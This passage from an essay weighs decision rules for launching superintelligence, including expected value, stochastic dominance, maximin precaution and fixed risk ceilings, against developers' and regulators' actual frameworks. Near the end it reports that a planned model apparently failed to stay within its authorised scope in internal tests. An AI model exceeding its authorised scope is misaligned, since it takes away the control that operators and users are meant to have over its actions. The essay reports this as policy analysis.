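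Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's practical answer to Pettigrew is that anyone who fears a long miserable future can work against its likely causes, such as permanent totalitarianism, and that making such a future tolerable is better than preventing it through extinction. They also doubt that extinction could be painless. Since people will not all voluntarily stop having children, someone trying to end humanity would have to use means such as war or engineered disease, and survivors of a failed attempt might be left with the miserable future it was meant to prevent.

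It is also unclear whose attitude to risk the decision rule should use, because a choice about humanity's future affects who will exist. Suppose a woman can have a child in her turbulent twenties or her stable thirties. The earlier child would be equally likely to have a very happy or a very unhappy life, and would grow up cautious. The later child would be certain of a satisfactory life, and would grow up to love risk. Whichever child she has, the other choice would have been better by that child's attitude to risk, because a cautious person would favour the certain life and a risk-lover would favour the gamble. *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future* notes more generally that nobody has found an acceptable way to combine attitudes to risk when the population may vary.

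For superintelligence, the possibility of lasting misery makes caution more important. Suppose the launch also has a 1 per cent chance of giving everyone 1,400 years that are as bad as the good years would be good. Judged by expected value, this lowers the highest acceptable risk of immediate death from 97 to 95 per cent. Under the rule that squares the chance of success, the limit falls three times as far, from 83 to 77 per cent. But if a world without superintelligence were more likely to end in permanent tyranny, a cautious assessor would have an extra reason to launch.

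### Ranking options without an average

An assessor who distrusts averages can use stochastic dominance, a comparison that hardly anyone rejects. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value and more likely to reach at least one. For example, a lottery ticket with a 2 per cent chance of 100 dollars dominates one with a 1 per cent chance of the same prize. The comparison doesn't require an exact measure of value, and it still works when the expected value is infinite.

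This alone implies nothing about whether to launch. Refusing gives a better chance of at least 40 years, and launching gives a better chance of at least 1,400. Neither option dominates unless *x* is 0 or 100 per cent.

People who care about the total value in the world must add the result of their choice to a background value that they cannot affect. In *Exceeding Expectations*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2018) found that when they are uncertain enough about this background value, an option with a higher expected value often dominates, even if it does not when considered alone.

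We can apply this to the launch. Suppose other things in the world, good or bad, add an unknown amount of value, measured in years of life per person, and the chance of larger amounts shrinks exponentially in both directions. If this background value is typically 10 years per person away from its central value, launching dominates refusing only when *x* is below about 2 per cent. If it is typically 100 years away, the limit is 67 per cent, and if it is typically 1,400 years away, the limit is 95.5 per cent, close to the 97 per cent from expected value. The limit rises because a more uncertain background makes the total less predictable under either option, so the guaranteed 40 years does less to ensure that the total reaches any given level.

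This supports expected value for ordinary gambles without requiring anyone to accept fanatical ones. But it depends on counting value that the decision doesn't affect, such as how many happy or miserable creatures live in distant galaxies. An assessor who counts only the people alive today has far less background value to be uncertain about, so the result may not help her at all.

Tarsney proposes the principle as a complete replacement for expected value, so when neither option dominates, there is no rational basis for preferring either. Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, calls that absurd and would keep dominance as a backup for cases where expected values fail. Using it as a backup seems safer here. A government that must decide whether to allow a launch cannot wait for one option to dominate, because waiting is itself one of the options.

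### Precaution and the worst case of refusing

Few defenders of precaution want to apply maximin to every decision, since it would rule out everyday risks such as crossing a road. The debate is about when maximin makes sense.

In *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), Nassim Taleb, Rupert Read and colleagues reserve strict precaution for threats of ruin, meaning irreversible harm that can spread through a whole system. A society that keeps accepting small chances of ruin will almost certainly be ruined, so they think no benefit can compensate for such risks. They put the burden of proof on whoever wants to introduce the danger. They treat the risks of nuclear power as mostly local, which leaves room for ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Under their rule, a superintelligence that could kill everyone clearly calls for strict precaution.

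In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner adapts an idea of John Rawls and accepts maximin if three conditions hold: the decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and the other options could have outcomes they find unacceptable. He also requires the threats to be realistic, so that nobody can block a project by inventing a disaster.

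There are clearly no reliable probabilities for superintelligence, since expert estimates range from a fraction of 1 per cent to near certainty. Extinction is also an outcome that most people would call unacceptable. The dispute is over how much the gains matter. Someone who is content with 40 more years may care little about another 1,360, in which case Gardiner's conditions hold for her, but they do not hold for a dying patient. Applying this rule therefore still requires judging how much a longer life is worth, even though the rule was meant to avoid estimating benefits.

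Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who has long criticised the precautionary principle, thinks maximin is usually a terrible rule for regulators. In *Maximin* (2020), he accepts it when the worst cases are bad enough, especially when nobody can assign probabilities to them. But he warns that eliminating a danger may be very costly or sacrifice very large gains. A new technology may offer what he calls miracles, which are extraordinarily good outcomes whose probability is equally unknown, such as a cure for ageing.

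His older objection is that every option carries risks, so a rule against taking risks forbids all of them, including doing nothing. In the simplified case, refusing looked safe only because we assumed that it guaranteed 40 years. Suppose that without superintelligence there is a 1 per cent chance that engineered diseases or war will soon kill everyone. Extinction is then the worst case of both options, and maximin ranks refusing, with its 1 per cent risk, no higher than a launch with a 90 per cent risk. To prefer refusing, an assessor has to compare probabilities, which maximin was supposed to make unnecessary.

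A weaker version of Taleb and colleagues' rule survives this objection: the best option is the one with the lowest total chance of ruin. On McAleese's estimates, that would usually mean delay. Bostrom's other reply is that refusing to build superintelligence condemns everyone alive to death within decades. This does not apply to the rule, which concerns the survival of humanity as a whole and not of individual people. That focus is a strength only if humanity's survival matters more than the lives of the people who make it up.

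### Fixed limits on risk

A risk ceiling is a compromise between maximin and expected value. It allows some risk but fixes the maximum in advance, whatever the expected benefits. One reason to want a ceiling is that the people who estimate the benefits often profit from a launch and can always raise their estimates. Another is that a regulator can enforce a ceiling without deciding what a 1,400-year life is worth.

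The proposed limits are very far apart. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and others suggest a ceiling of 0.001 per cent per century. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives an example ceiling on existential risk of 1 per cent per company per month. The table converts these limits and two from other industries into annual probabilities.

| Limit | As stated | Over one year |
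|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and others | 0.001% per century | 1 in 10 million |
| Aircraft (United States) | 1 in 1 billion per flight-hour for a catastrophic failure condition | 1 in 114,000 for an aircraft always in the air |
| Nuclear plants (United States) | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for damage to the core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor |
| AI Futures Project | 1% per company per month | 11% for one company, 30% for three |

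Per hour, the AI Futures Project's example threshold is about 14,000 times the aircraft limit, for an event far worse than a crash. The group itself calls the threshold "enormously high", and it does not describe an acceptable risk. The group started from the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed that Gan also uses, supposed that regulation could lower this to about 40 per cent while keeping the United States ahead of China, and spread the remaining risk over three companies and the months of development. The threshold could be lower if China regulated its own companies, so it assumes the baseline in which a rival builds anyway. Someone who rejects that baseline has no reason to accept the threshold.

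In other industries, government agencies commonly define acceptable risk by weighing a technology's benefits against its possible harm, according to CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, which covers nuclear energy, aviation, food and medicines. American nuclear policy also compares one risk with another. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 safety goals, a reactor accident should add at most 0.1 per cent to the average neighbour's risk of dying promptly in an accident. Regulators can measure the existing risk because ordinary accidents kill people every year, but nobody has a comparable record for existential catastrophes.

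A low ceiling can therefore cause a large loss of life that is easy to overlook. Suppose a launch has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, and would otherwise end all death at once. Lowering the risk to Hendrycks's 0.001 per cent would save, on average, 80 million of the 8 billion people alive today. But at 62 million deaths a year, if the wait lasted more than about sixteen months, more of them would die during it than the lower risk would save. Someone who counts future generations could still support a much longer wait, but readers cannot tell from the ceiling alone whether it was set with those generations in mind.

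A high monthly ceiling has the opposite fault, because it lets the total risk grow too large. Under a ceiling of 1 per cent a month, one company could run a 26 per cent risk over 30 months, and three companies could together run a risk of about 60 per cent. In Gan's scenario, the monthly ceiling and the limit on delay together guarantee only that the total risk stays below 77 per cent. He suggests that a risk budget for the whole period would limit the total directly. AIGI (2025), an AI governance group at Oxford, notes that most discussion concerns individual companies, although society bears their combined risk.

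Once a company is below the ceiling, it has no further reason to reduce the risk, even if doing so would be easy. Combining the rules would be better. A regulator could forbid any launch above the ceiling and require a company below it to show that further delay, or another safeguard, would do more harm than good. AIGI thinks benefits should be considered alongside risks, but adds that they remain hard to estimate.

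Someone also has to measure the risk. The AI Futures Project proposes giving outside assessors the same access as a company's employees and taking a weighted average of their estimates. It acknowledges that companies would press the assessors to call their systems safe, and that a hostile government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. Limits on computing power are easier to check, but they slow both safe and dangerous work.

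It also matters who sets the threshold. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) asked 166 experts about 98 statements. The experts generally agreed that neither AI companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, and that there should be several types of threshold for different purposes.

### What developers and regulators do

In practice, developers mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, because they can test capabilities more easily than they can estimate the probability of a catastrophe. They then specify which safeguards a model needs once it passes a threshold.

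Anthropic's policy as of September 2025 required stricter safeguards for any model that could fully automate the work of one of the company's entry-level researchers, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025). Anthropic also had to write an "affirmative case" that the model did not pose unacceptable misalignment risk. This was a test of absolute risk, although the policy did not define "unacceptable" numerically.

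Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 around regular risk reports and published plans for improving safety. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over competitors. The change moves the policy from absolute risk towards marginal risk. A company with no lead can now argue that if it stopped, a competitor would only create the same danger. As with the two workshops on the island, that argument depends on an accurate forecast of what the rival will do. Anthropic still postponed its next training run in November, so a company can pause without having pledged to.

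The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also combines the two approaches. Models with "High" capability in a dangerous field need safeguards before release, and models with "Critical" capability need them during development as well. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, another absolute standard without a number. But OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable protection. To do so, it must disclose the change publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. This is stricter than a test of marginal risk alone, because OpenAI must consider the overall risk, although it makes that judgement itself.

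The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also lets developers set their own ceiling on risk. Those who sign it define measurable tiers of risk in advance, explain which tiers they consider acceptable, and keep a margin for error. They should go ahead with a model only if they have found its risks acceptable. Two companies could therefore both follow the code with very different ceilings, though each has to justify its own to the regulator.

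OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows that a risk limit can lead to restricted access rather than a ban. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named the model its first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, and it began releasing it two days later. A small group of testers got the full cyber abilities, while the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. This approach let most users have most of the benefits. It makes sense if the main danger is misuse, because a company can then reduce the risk by controlling who can use which abilities. But it depends on the refusals holding up against determined users, and it does less to limit what the system might do unasked.

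That second danger seems to be why OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Restricting access is a poor remedy, since a system that exceeds its instructions may do so for a careful customer as well as a malicious one. Expected value could also support the decision, without any special caution. A short delay loses little if the model is not about to help cure a disease, and OpenAI can still release it later, but it may not be able to undo the damage from an early release.

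We can't tell from either decision which rule OpenAI would follow if the benefits were as large as Bostrom supposes and a rival were about to launch. OpenAI argues in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that democratic governments should decide the pace of AI, rather than "any one lab, company, or special interest group". A government that accepted the task would first have to decide how much weight to give long lives, future people and the worst case, because no existing framework sets those weights.
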